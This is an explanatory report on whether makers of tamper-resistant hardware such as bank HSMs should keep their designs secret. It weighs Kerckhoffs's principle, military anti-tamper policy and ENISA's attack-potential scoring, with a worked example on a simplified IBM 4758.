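# Should tamper-resistant hardware designs be kept secret?

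## What tamper resistance is and what there is to keep secret

Tamper resistance refers to physical measures that make it hard to open, read or alter a device without setting off a defence or leaving a trace. Bank cards, SIM cards, the chips that tie a printer to its maker's ink cartridges, and the modules that encrypt customers' PINs in cash machines all rely on it. Anderson, in the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020), traces the idea to weighted naval codebooks, which a crew facing capture could sink, and to mechanical cipher machines that lost their key settings when someone opened the case.

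Makers of tamper-resistant devices commonly keep the details of their defences confidential. Cryptographers instead publish their algorithms and expect them to remain secure against an opponent who knows everything except the key. Whether hardware makers have good reason to do otherwise depends on what they are hiding, since the "design" of even a small device includes several different things.

### An example device

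A hardware security module, or HSM, is a small computer in a sealed case that stores cryptographic keys and uses them for its owner. HSMs grew out of Mikhail Atalla's proposal in the 1970s for a black box to manage bank PINs. In early models, the key memory's power supply ran through switches on the lid, so lifting the lid wiped the keys.

The example device in this and later sections is a simplified version of the IBM 4758, an HSM that went on sale in 1997. In *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1999) describe how their team at IBM built the 4758. A processor and a small memory for keys sit together on a circuit board. The board is surrounded by the mesh, a fine pattern of conductors whose electrical properties change when something pierces it. The IBM team layered several of these meshes, wrapped them around the package like gift wrap and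 set it all in a potting compound, a filler that hardens into a solid block. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the compound, so an attacker has trouble finding them or cutting into the block without disturbing them. Only a thin flexible cable leaves the package, passing between the folds of the mesh.

A monitoring circuit checks the mesh for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. When it detects one, it grounds the power line of the key memory, which loses its contents almost at once, and holds the rest of the device in reset. This is called key erasure, or zeroization, and it works even if the main processor has crashed, because it doesn't involve the processor. Severe cold or ionising radiation can make a memory chip keep its data after the power has gone, so the device has sensors for both. It also has sensors for abnormal supply voltage. A battery keeps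 the key memory and the alarm circuit running while the card is unplugged.

The battery is a drawback. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Makes A Chip Tamper-Proof?*, the payment-card industry requires the battery in a shop terminal to last two years and still have enough charge to respond once to tampering. A physically unclonable function (PUF) can remove the need for a battery. A PUF is a circuit or structure that derives a device's secret from random manufacturing variation instead of storing it. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a version that uses the mesh, whose capacitances differ slightly from one enclosure to the next. The device measures them at start-up to compute a key that unlocks all its other keys. Damage to the enclosure changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer compute the right key. Changes in the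 environment also shift the measurements, and the designer has to correct for them without hiding the signs of an attack.

The remaining part of the example device lets people rely on it remotely. At the end of manufacture, the device generates a key pair internally, keeps the private key and exports the public key. The maker then signs a certificate for that public key. After this, the device can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity and state, including the software it is running. Anyone with the maker's public key can check the signature. If an intrusion causes the private key to be erased, the device can no longer sign attestations.

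### Three aims that call for different defences

In *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), Weingart compares some physical defences to a bank vault, because they slow attackers down by being hard to break through. Weingart calls only these defences "tamper resistant", while this report uses the term more broadly. Other defences work like a burglar alarm. They provide tamper response, which means they react automatically when they detect tampering, for example by erasing keys or disabling the device. Seals, brittle covers and paint that changes colour when scratched provide tamper evidence, meaning that opening or altering the device leaves traces an inspector can find.

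Which of these a device needs depends on what its owner wants to prevent. Smith and Weingart give the example of an electronic wallet that holds a private key and a cash balance. An attacker who reads the key can pose as the wallet. Reading the balance does little harm, but changing it creates money. Preventing an attacker from reading a secret and preventing him from changing the device's behaviour are therefore separate aims. Key erasure serves the first much better than the second, because an attacker who wanted the processor still has it after the key is erased.

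Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the same distinction for AI chips that would carry out checks on behalf of regulators or rival states. If the purpose is to protect confidential data, they want a chip that detects tampering to delete its data and keys, and they want other parties to learn of the break-in so that nobody trusts the chip again. If the purpose is to stop the owner from running the chip without the checks, deletion is not enough, and tampering has to disable the chip permanently. IBM's current card, the 4770, both destroys its secrets and becomes permanently inoperable when it detects tampering, according to IBM's data sheet.

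The third aim is to show that someone opened the box. Weingart points out that traces of tampering are worthless if nobody looks for them. Smith and Weingart declined to rely on tamper evidence alone for the 4758. They feared that a skilled attacker could reassemble a card well enough to fool trained analysts, and they doubted that anyone suitable would inspect it. The customer who unpacks the card lacks the training and may be the attacker, while the manufacturer has the training but may not want the liability for wrongly declaring a card untouched. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence could suffice where inspectors have access to the chips and misuse need not be stopped at once, since a cheat would have to tamper undetected with a large fraction of the chips in a data centre. The two conclusions differ mostly because of the setting. IBM was selling single cards to customers whom nobody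 would visit, and undetected tampering with one card was enough to do damage.

### Five kinds of information

The maker of the example device could hide five kinds of information: the architecture, the layout and materials, the parameters, the evaluation findings and the keys. Design secrecy means withholding any of the first four. An attacker gains something different from each.

The architecture is the set of parts and how they depend on one another. It includes the facts that the device has a mesh and a cold sensor, that a battery powers the alarm when the card is unplugged, and that erasure does not go through the processor. An attacker who knows the architecture knows what he has to overcome. Someone who hoped to preserve the key memory by chilling it, for example, could learn about the cold sensor by reading instead of by ruining a card. Much of this is already public for real devices.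 The security policy that IBM (2023) released for the certification of the 4770 includes a block diagram, a description of the four layers of firmware, a table of ports (one of which serves a sensor connected to the tamper controller) and a list of who may load which software.

Layout and materials are more specific details: the path of each conductor in the mesh, the spacing between conductors, the recipe for the potting compound, and the positions of the sensors underneath. Smith and Weingart published the principle that the conductors and the compound should resemble each other, but not the drawing or the recipe. An attacker who had the drawing could pick the most promising spot on the example device and plan for what lies below it. Otherwise he must buy cards and destroy them to make his own map, which the device is designed to make slow. Anderson reports that the 4758's mesh consisted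 of four overlapping zigzag patterns in a urethane sheet, and that an attacker cutting into it had difficulty even detecting the conductive path.

The parameters are the values that set when the defences act, such as the temperature that triggers erasure, the change in conductivity that counts as a break, or the delay between detection and response. They determine how much an attacker can do before the device responds. An attacker who knows how large a disturbance the alarm ignores can try to stay below that level, but without this knowledge he risks a card on every attempt.

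A maker cannot set the thresholds so tight that an attacker has no room, because an over-sensitive alarm destroys good devices. Anderson describes the choice as a trade-off between false alarms and missed ones, with temperature the worst source of trouble. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and Anderson and colleagues have bought security modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. Customers therefore have to know some of the limits. IBM's data sheet for the 4770 allows −34 °C to +60 °C for a card travelling in its insulated box with gel packs, and +1 °C to +60 °C for a card in storage. It also sets a minimum air pressure and warns that outside these limits the sensors may permanently disable the card. A reader can infer that the alarm should not trip inside the limits, but the data sheet does not specify exactly where it trips beyond them.

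Evaluation findings cover what testers tried when they attacked the device, how far they got and which weaknesses remain. Most such testing takes place under two certification systems, FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules and has four levels of increasing security. Accredited laboratories test products against it for a validation programme that the United States and Canada run jointly. Common Criteria is an international framework in which licensed laboratories evaluate the security of products, national schemes certify the results and member states recognise one another's certificates. Its smartcard evaluators also count the design knowledge that an attack requires in the product's favour.

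The public result can be very brief. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for IBM's 4769 card, contains an overall rating of Level 4 (the highest) under the previous version of the standard and a short description of the product, but no account of attacks. The full findings could be the most valuable document of all to an attacker. If the testers of the example device had noticed a weak place where the cable leaves the package, a sentence saying so would spare the attacker most of the work of studying the drawings. A record of failed attempts would also help, since the attacker would not have to repeat them.

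Buyers lack the findings as well, and a certificate is a poor substitute for them. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, warns that a module can conform to the standard and still not be secure. For example, the 4758 was the first product to earn Level 4, and Anderson's group spent years on it without finding a way to attack its hardware. But they did find flaws in the commands of the banking software that most owners ran on it, and a programmer with access to the host computer could use these flaws to extract PINs or keys. The certificate had covered only the hardware, as a buyer would have known if they could have read what the testers had and had not examined.

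An attacker who has the keys no longer needs the other four. Whoever holds the example device's private key can sign attestations in its name from any computer, without touching the enclosure. Smith and Weingart explain why nothing else can take the key's place. They considered how to recognise a genuine card whose alarm had gone off by accident, and concluded that the problem was basically unsolvable, because a dedicated adversary can see, and so reproduce, every aspect of an untampered card except the secret in its protected memory.

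Extracting a per-device key compromises only that device, but if a shared secret is extracted or leaked once, every device that holds it is compromised. Anderson contrasts satellite-television cards, which often had a universal key, so that anyone who broke one could go into business selling counterfeits, with bank cards, where a break lets the thief loot one account.

### The question

Sorting the information this way helps reconcile accounts of industry practice that seem to conflict. Anderson describes smartcard makers who demand non-disclosure agreements and keep even their instruction sets proprietary, and calls IBM an honourable exception because it documented its system from the beginning. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top FIPS rating in 2025, from IBM and a firm called Private Machines, and found little public information about either firm's tamper-resistant features.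 These accounts are compatible because Anderson is praising the documentation of IBM's software interface, while Petrie and Aarne are looking for details of the physical defences, which a maker can withhold even if it documents the interface. Makers often withhold these details deliberately. Michael Chen of the design-software company Mentor told Semiconductor Engineering that documenting a technique can give adversaries too much information.

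A design can be kept secret from some people and shown to others. Smith and Weingart wrote that IBM could show customers the 4758's design criteria and code listings under special contract, and that a customer who doubted what was inside could open several cards and check. An evaluation laboratory sees more than most buyers do, and a rival manufacturer with a good microscope may discover details the maker wanted to keep secret.

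Nobody in this debate proposes to publish private keys. The dispute is over which of the other four kinds of information (the architecture, the layout and materials, the parameters, and the evaluation findings) a maker should keep secret, from whom, and for how long. Any answer has to take into account that an attacker can buy a sample on the first day of sale and that the device may stay in service for years.

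## Kerckhoffs's principle and whether its reasons apply to hardware

Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule against depending on a secret design in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), as the second of six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The system must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs explained that by secrecy he meant secrecy of the material part of the system (the tables, codebooks or machines that people need in order to use it), not of the key.

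Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. A few people exchanging letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious scheme, but army commanders cannot change their arrangements whenever they like. If many officers carry the same codebook, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement, even if every clerk is honest. An army that depended on keeping the book secret would have to restrict it more or less to the commanders-in-chief, and he considered this the main defect of the systems of his day. By contrast, his third requirement was that correspondents be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

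The mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), that the enemy "knows the system being used" and lacks only the key. Real codebreakers often don't know the system, but Shannon had two answers to this. First, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Second, an unknown system can be treated as part of the key. If a codebreaker doesn't know which of three types of cipher was used, he has to guess the type along with the rest of the key.

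Shannon's second answer gives a way to measure the value of hiding a design. If an attacker knows only that a cipher is one of three equally likely types, hiding the type adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the key, while a modern key commonly has 128 bits or more. A hidden design is also a poor key because all users share it and cannot easily change it.

Computer scientists took up the principle in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which discusses protection mechanisms in both hardware and software, Saltzer and Schroeder listed "open design" among eight design principles (the page is reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). They wrote that a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical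 users can check that it is adequate. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that not everyone agreed, especially people used to military security. Those people accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some would still have kept the design secret because secrecy might make breaking in harder and, especially, more likely to be detected. The risk of detection is concrete for a device with a tamper response, since the attacker can lose a device with each failed experiment.

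### Designing for a captured copy and publishing the design

The people in the footnote accepted one claim and rejected another, but later debates often treated the two as one. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, separated them in a 2009 post to Risks Digest, a mailing list about the dangers of computer systems. He pointed out that Kerckhoffs required a system to stay secure even if the enemy got hold of it, but did not advocate publishing it. It is a separate question whether a designer gains more by publishing the design, so that many people look for flaws, or by keeping it secret, so that attackers have more to do. Bellovin doubted that this question had a single answer. He suspected that breaking a cipher is much harder without the algorithm, although people have done it.

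*Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes another of Bellovin's posts. He had spoken to a former official at the US National Security Agency whose centre assumed that serial number 1 of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Bellovin saw nothing wrong with trying to keep a design secret as well, once its designer had assumed the enemy would have the device, because secrecy adds another obstacle. His example was the German Enigma machine. British codebreakers were held up because they did not know the fixed wiring between its keyboard and its rotors, which was not part of the key.

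Kerckhoffs went somewhat further than Bellovin's reading suggests. He urged the French war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. But his aim was to train officers, who would avoid the blunders that give keys away once they had studied ciphers and learned to break them. This is a good reason to explain a device to its users. The owner of an HSM needs thorough documentation of the software interface because he can lose keys by misusing its commands, but he has no comparable use for a drawing of the mesh.

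Four reasons commonly appear in support of the principle:

- Designs leak sooner or later.
- The owner of a system can replace a lost key cheaply, but not a lost design.
- A good key makes the attacker's work grow exponentially with its length, so nothing else needs hiding.
- Outside reviewers find flaws that the designers missed.

Only the point about outside review is a reason to publish. The others show at most that secrecy is unreliable or unnecessary, and a maker could accept all of them and still keep its design secret. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) extended the argument about outside review to hardware, writing that people are less likely to repair concealed flaws and attackers are more likely to exploit them. Whether that holds for physical defences depends on who examines them and whether anyone can act on the findings. The other three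 reasons can be tested on the example device, the simplified IBM 4758.

### How the design of a physical defence gets out

Kerckhoffs worried about capture on the battlefield, but someone who wants to study the example device can buy one. Every card contains its own mesh, sensors and potting compound, whereas an intercepted message does not contain the cipher algorithm that produced it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* notes that a serious enemy can buy or steal devices, take them apart and examine the chips under a microscope, and can also bribe or threaten the people who know the design.

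Attackers cannot learn all four kinds of design information this way. The architecture is largely public already, and anyone willing to destroy enough cards can recover the layout and materials. The parameters take more effort, because an attacker can learn them only by setting off the alarm. The evaluation findings are in the files of the maker, the testing laboratory and the certifying authority, not in the card, so an attacker can get them only through those organisations' staff or computers.

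The claim that designs leak is therefore strongest for the layout, which makers often try hardest to protect, and weakest for the test reports. Only evidence from real attacks can show how long a leak takes and what resources the attacker needs. But a card may stay in service for a decade, and a maker who depends on secrecy needs the design to stay secret that long.

### Replacing a lost key and a lost design

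*Moths to the Flame* explains that people assume a well-informed enemy because changing keys is easy and changing the entire system is not. The difference is greater for hardware. If the drawing of the mesh leaks, the maker can send out new firmware for cards that customers have already installed, but it cannot change their mesh, silicon or enclosure. It has to design a new mesh for the next model, pay for another evaluation and wait for customers to replace their old cards.

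How easily a lost key can be replaced depends on the kind of key. Suppose a bank owns 1,000 cards. If an attacker extracts a key unique to one card, the bank retires that card and stops trusting its certificate. If he extracts a secret that the maker built into every card, all 1,000 are compromised at once. That is worse than losing the design drawing, which only makes the cards easier to attack.

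Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential, but also "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the upheavals of a long campaign. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to an English edition of his article, remarks that people often forget the clause about replacing keys and how it interacts with the second requirement. A designer who permanently fixes a key in a chip makes this mistake, because the key becomes as hard to replace as the design.

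So this reason is stronger for hardware than for ciphers, provided that each device has its own keys. It shows that a maker should not rely on a secret design to protect its customers, but not that the maker should publish the design. Publication is also irreversible, and a maker who publishes the design of a weak mesh cannot retract it or repair the cards that use it.

### Key length and layers of mesh

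A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If an attacker has no better method than trying them one by one, each added bit doubles the work. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every value of a 128-bit key.

A large number of keys protects a message only if a codebreaker has no shortcut to trying them all. Shannon's example is a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, yet some 50 letters of an English message are usually enough to leave only one plausible solution. A codebreaker can find it from letter frequencies, using the kind of reasoning that Kerckhoffs demonstrates on a short French message. If a cipher has no such shortcut, the designer can lengthen the key with little extra work until keeping the algorithm secret would add no useful protection.

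A physical barrier has no equivalent of the key length. Suppose a skilled attacker needs 10 days (an invented figure) to get through each layer of mesh without setting off the alarm. The table compares adding layers to this mesh with adding bits to a key.

| Bits or layers added | Time to search for the key | Time to get through the mesh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × the original | 10 days (1 × the original) |
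| 1 | 2 × | 20 days (2 ×) |
| 2 | 4 × | 30 days (3 ×) |
| 10 | 1,024 × | 110 days (11 ×) |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 × | 210 days (21 ×) |

The maker also reaches a limit on adding layers sooner than on adding key bits, because each layer makes the package thicker, traps more heat and adds conductors that can fail and cause a false alarm.

One could object that the table ignores the tamper response. If each layer independently catches half of all attempts, and each catch ruins the card, an attacker needs an average of two cards to get through one layer, four to get through two, and 1,024 to get through ten. The number of cards doubles with every layer, just as the length of a key search doubles with every bit added to the key.

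This would be right if the attacker's chances stayed the same, but they improve with each card he ruins. A wrong guess at a key rules out only that value, whereas a ruined card shows him where the conductors run and how the compound behaves when he cuts it. If practice raises his chance of passing each layer to 95%, he gets through ten layers in about 60% of attempts and needs fewer than two cards on average. Design secrecy is useful because an attacker without the drawing has to use up time and cards to learn these things. But the benefit is limited, and it disappears once someone has learned enough to teach others.

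More fundamentally, an attacker who gets inside the enclosure can read the key instead of having to search for it. Bellovin described cryptography as replacing the insecurity of a communication link with the insecurity of a key, on the assumption that a few keys are easier to protect than many kilometres of wire. In the example device, the enclosure protects those few keys, so its own insecurity cannot be replaced with that of another key. However long the key is, the card's security depends on the easiest way to get at it. This is true even if the mesh serves as a PUF. An attacker who has damaged such a mesh cannot rebuild the device's secret from the drawing, but a longer secret would not make the mesh harder to pierce unnoticed.

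Kerckhoffs discussed a version of this problem. Some of his contemporaries thought a cipher only needed to resist codebreakers for three or four hours, because battlefield orders soon become outdated. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that a codebreaker who has solved one message can instantly read every other message in the same key.

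Physical barriers always work by delaying the attacker. In the example device the delay can be short, because the mesh only has to keep the attacker out until the alarm has erased the keys. If the attacker finds a way round the alarm, both of Kerckhoffs's replies apply. The keys may be valuable for years, and the method that opened one card will probably open the next.

### Whether the principle covers implementations

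A card's design is its plan, and its implementation is the particular conductors, thresholds and lines of firmware. In *Increased security through open source*, Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) observe that the two hardly differed in 1883, but today a system can have a sound design and a faulty implementation. They say Kerckhoffs's principle "absolutely" applies to source code as well as to designs.

Their argument depends on distinguishing security, exposure and risk. They measure a system's security by the number and severity of its vulnerabilities. Its exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, which also depends on whether attackers know about the vulnerabilities. Risk combines exposure with the damage an attack would do. Publishing source code adds no bugs, so at first it leaves security unchanged, but it increases exposure by making the existing bugs easier to find. Then users and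 outside experts find and fix bugs, and developers take more care because others will see sloppy work.

Hoepman and Jacobs argue that keeping the code closed only postpones the exposure. Attackers can take a program apart without the source, while users must wait for the vendor to issue a patch and cannot judge how exposed they are in the meantime. Hoepman and Jacobs cite evidence that patches for open-source software appear almost twice as fast as patches for closed software.

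They list several objections themselves. Reviewers can usually find the logical errors in a design, but code will always contain some bugs, and an attacker needs only one that the defender hasn't fixed. Publishing the code also doesn't guarantee that anyone qualified will read it, although attackers surely will.

Hoepman and Jacobs set the most serious limit for hardware at the start. They discuss software for general-purpose computers and say that different considerations may apply to embedded systems, which are hard to patch. They accept the rise in exposure because patches soon end it. This reasoning holds for the card's firmware but not for its mesh, where any weakness that publication reveals remains until the last card goes out of service.

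Part of the case for publishing designs still applies to hardware. Buyers could judge how exposed a published mesh really is, and its designers would have a reason to take care. But the timing of publication matters more than it does for software, because the maker can correct a drawing cheaply before production and cannot correct it afterwards.

The implementation must still withstand capture, because anyone who captures a card has its implementation, including any mistakes that the drawings do not show.

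### An argument that obscurity can provide security

*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) uses game theory to dispute the principle. In a game of imperfect information, a player knows what kind of opponent he faces but not what cards the opponent holds. In a game of incomplete information, he doesn't know the kind of opponent either. Pavlovic compares the mechanism of a lock to the kind of opponent, and the key to the cards. Shannon's assumption then makes security a game of imperfect information. Pavlovic argues that security is instead a game of incomplete information, in which a defender can improve his odds by studying the attacker and hiding his own methods.

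Pavlovic then asks why people can hide a key but not a program, when both are strings of bits. He answers that encrypted data only have to stay secret, while a disguised program also has to run. Theorists have proved that some programs cannot do their job without giving away their code. Copy protection on DVDs has a similar weakness, because the disc has to carry the key for anyone to play it, and an attacker only needs to learn where the key is stored. Pavlovic therefore concedes that reverse engineering is generally easy.

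Pavlovic looks for useful obscurity in the attack instead. An attacker who can see the entire system still has to invent a way to break it, which can be difficult even if the finished attack runs quickly. He calls this difficulty logical complexity and defines it using the shortest program that turns a description of the system *S* into the attack *A*, or the fastest such program if several are equally short. The program's running time is the logical distance D(*S*, *A*). A system is logically secure if this distance is large for every attack on it.

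Pavlovic's example is a system that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, so an attack may well exist, but finding it would be nearly as hard as finding the proof, which carries a million-dollar prize. He suggests that such a system could safely guard a bank account holding that amount.

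Pavlovic assumes that the attacker already has the system's code, so this is not an argument for hiding designs. If it succeeds, it shows that a fully known system can be hard to attack, which is what Kerckhoffs wanted. But it is far from practical use, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that turns one thing into another, and Pavlovic leaves the techniques for building logically secure systems to future work. Also, once one person has invented an attack, others can copy it.

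The game-theoretic part favours hiding the design, but it applies poorly to hardware. In Pavlovic's model, the defender gains an advantage by luring the attacker to places where the defender can watch him, and then adapting. The maker of the example device cannot watch an attacker who has the card in his own workshop, where he can study it for as long as he likes. Nor can the maker change that card's mesh if it learns of the attack. Pavlovic's argument still gives some support to the weaker claim that hiding a design makes inventing an attack more work.

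### What the principle requires of a physical defence

A maker who follows Kerckhoffs has to plan for a full-design adversary, an attacker who has every design file and document and can buy sample devices, but does not have the keys. The maker should estimate how much time, skill and equipment such an attacker would need and how many cards he would ruin, and compare this with what the attacker would gain. Kerckhoffs asked only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically, and a physical barrier cannot meet a higher standard, so the defence does not have to be unbeatable.

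Suppose the keys in one card are worth $1 million to a thief. One maker's card costs $3 million to break with the drawings and $5 million without them. It meets the requirement, and the secrecy of the drawings adds an extra margin. Another maker's card costs $300,000 to break with the drawings and $2 million without them. No thief can profit from attacking it today, but it fails the requirement because a single leak would make every card in service worth attacking. To fix this, the maker has to build a stronger barrier or reduce what a thief can gain from one card, rather than guard the drawings more closely.

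Neither maker has to publish anything to satisfy the second requirement. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from computer security, accept that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack. They consider it a mistake to rely on secrecy, but they do not ask developers to disclose every detail. They also warn that secrecy tends to weaken systems indirectly over time.

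A buyer cannot tell from the outside whether a card would stay secure if its design leaked. If the maker keeps the design secret, the buyer needs other evidence, such as a report from independent testers who had the full design and recorded the resources they needed to break in.

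## How much work secrecy adds to an attack, and how long it lasts

In the last example, hiding the drawings added $2 million to the cost of breaking the strong card and $1.7 million to the cost of breaking the weak one. Those figures were made up, but people who favour design secrecy think the real margin is large enough to matter. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the makers of top-rated modules publish so little because hardware security is "more offense-dominant" than cryptography, meaning it favours the attacker more. The designer of an enclosure can't do the equivalent of lengthening a key, and so has good reason to welcome any extra delay, including the time an attacker loses by not having the drawings.

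Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the current modules from IBM and Private Machines. That is weak evidence for secrecy, because the modules may simply be well built, and a government that had broken one would probably not announce it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available.

### Why armed forces hide their defences

The argument for secrecy is strongest for weapons. *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) lists three ways military technology falls into the wrong hands: foreign sale, accidental loss, and capture by an enemy. That year the Pentagon adopted a policy of "anti-tamper" protection for critical technology. Examples of this protection in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), an audit for the US Senate, include software encryption and coatings that make a component hard to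 take apart without damaging it.

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical technology. An opponent who takes a weapon apart could develop countermeasures, copy the technology or alter the system. The department doesn't expect to prevent this forever. In *What Is Anti Tamper*, its anti-tamper office promises only "significant longevity" for the technology it protects.

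Woods (2022), the Pentagon's director of anti-tamper, described the threat in *Critical Program Information Identification* as hands-on reverse engineering of equipment that may be outside American control. Guards, vetted staff and computer security protect a weapon's design until the weapon leaves American hands. After that, the protection has to be built into the weapon. In *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update*, Woods (2023) explained that the Pentagon bases a technology's level of protection on how its loss would affect the United States' military advantage, and how much time and money it would take to regain that advantage.

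The directive makes the Secretary of the Air Force responsible for guidance on what to classify about anti-tamper, but it doesn't list what the guidance covers. The Department of Defense's *PPP Outline and Guidance* (2011) gives more detail on the plans that weapons programmes write to protect their technology. If a programme has an anti-tamper plan, it is an appendix to the protection plan. The department commonly classifies information about threats and vulnerabilities as SECRET or higher, and it may also classify detailed descriptions of critical components. It therefore most consistently hides what corresponds to a commercial maker's evaluation findings, and hides the layout and materials case by case.

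DSCA, the agency that administers US arms sales to foreign governments, discloses in its standard terms that weapons may contain anti-tamper protection. It also assures buyers that the protection won't interfere with operation or maintenance if they follow the technical documentation. Buyers therefore know that their weapons may be protected, but not whether they are or how.

Kerckhoffs's advice is harder to follow for a weapon than for a bank's HSM. A bank can replace its keys if a thief extracts them from the HSM, but a state that captures a missile may want to learn how its guidance works, and nobody can revoke that knowledge. The designer can't move all the secrecy into a replaceable key when the design itself needs protecting. The state also has laboratories, specialists and perhaps years to work on the missile, and it may need to succeed only once.

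Delay still helps a lot because military technology loses its value with age. A defence only needs to last until the technology it protects has become ordinary. Woods lists progress in commercial technology among the changes that can erode an advantage and prompt the department to reassess whether something still needs protection.

Classification also hinders the defender. When GAO examined the programme in 2008, the Navy was building a database of the technologies that each part of the department considered critical, so that different programmes would protect them equally well. The Missile Defense Agency was not contributing, because its information was classified above the level the database could hold. If one programme office identified a technology as critical and another did not, an opponent could study it in the less protected weapon.

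The Pentagon explains in its policies why delaying an attack is valuable. A maker deciding whether to keep a drawing secret also needs to know how long secrecy would delay one.

### How European evaluators score design knowledge

The nearest thing to a standard measure comes from the European Union's version of Common Criteria certification. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, a February 2025 draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out how evaluators should score attacks on devices such as HSMs, payment terminals and the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours. National certification authorities endorsed the draft that March, but it was not binding when ENISA published it because the European Commission had not yet adopted it.

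Evaluators divide an attack into two phases. Identification means devising the attack and showing once that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another device, and ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this by following the first attacker's step-by-step instructions. Evaluators award points in each phase for everything the attacker needs.

| What the attacker needs | Points in identification | Points in exploitation |
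|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / up to a day / a week / a month / longer | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 7 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / experts in several fields | 0 / 1 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 3 / 6 |
| Design knowledge: public / restricted / sensitive | 0 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 |
| One sample: non-functional / functional / fully operational | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 |
| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / several bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
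| Opportunity: unlimited / easy / moderate / difficult | 0 / 1 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 |

Time means working time, so a month is 180 hours. If the attacker needs several samples, the evaluator multiplies the points for one sample by a factor that rises from 1.5 for two samples to 5 for more than ten. The attack with the lowest total across both phases determines the device's rating. That total must be at least 14 points for "basic" resistance, 16 for "enhanced-basic", 25 for "moderate" and 35 for "high".

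Design knowledge is public if anyone can easily get it or the maker gives it to every customer. It is restricted if the maker hands it out on request and records who received it. It is sensitive if it covers the internal design, which an attacker might have to get by deceiving employees or by exhaustive reverse engineering. A maker who keeps the drawings secret earns only one more point in identification than one who gives them to registered customers.

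ENISA also bars evaluators from awarding points again in exploitation for information that the attacker needed for identification, because the instructions already include whatever he learned from it. An evaluator who awards points for hidden information must explain why the attacker could not have made up for its absence with time and expertise. He must also check whether knowing the design would save the attacker enough time or samples to lower the total. So if he awards points for the drawings, he should not add the months that an attacker without them would have spent working them out.

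### One attack, scored with the design open and closed

Suppose an attacker wants to get through the mesh of the example device, the simplified IBM 4758, and read its keys. The following assumptions are illustrative. With an open design, he needs 150 hours, experts in two fields, specialised equipment and four functional cards containing only test keys. Once he has written the instructions, one expert can repeat the attack in a week on one fully operational card. The attackers own the cards they work on, so opportunity adds no points.

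If the design is closed, the attacker can try to obtain the drawings, perhaps by bribing an employee, and then proceed as before. Or he can learn the layout without them by ruining more cards, which takes 400 hours and ten cards.

| | Open design | Closed design, attacker obtains the drawings | Closed design, attacker ruins more cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Expertise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
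| Design knowledge | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Samples | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Identification** | **15** | **18** | **21** |
| **Exploitation** | **14** | **14** | **14** |
| **Total** | **29** | **32** | **35** |
| Rating | Moderate | Moderate | High |

Exploitation scores the same in every column, with 3 points for time, 3 for expertise, 4 for the card and 4 for equipment. For the closed design, the evaluator should use the total of 32, because obtaining the drawings is the easier option for the attacker. The card is rated moderate whether its design is open or closed. An evaluator who awarded points for both the drawings and the extra time and cards would get 38 and wrongly rate the card as high.

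An attacker who obtains a sensitive design is in the same position as one who attacks an open design, except that his attack scores 3 more points for the knowledge. Secrecy can therefore add at most 3 points to the total, unless the person repeating the attack needs some further secret, which ENISA considers unusual. Those 3 points change the rating only if the device is already close to a threshold. For example, a card that scores between 32 and 34.5 with an open design would be rated high with a closed one.

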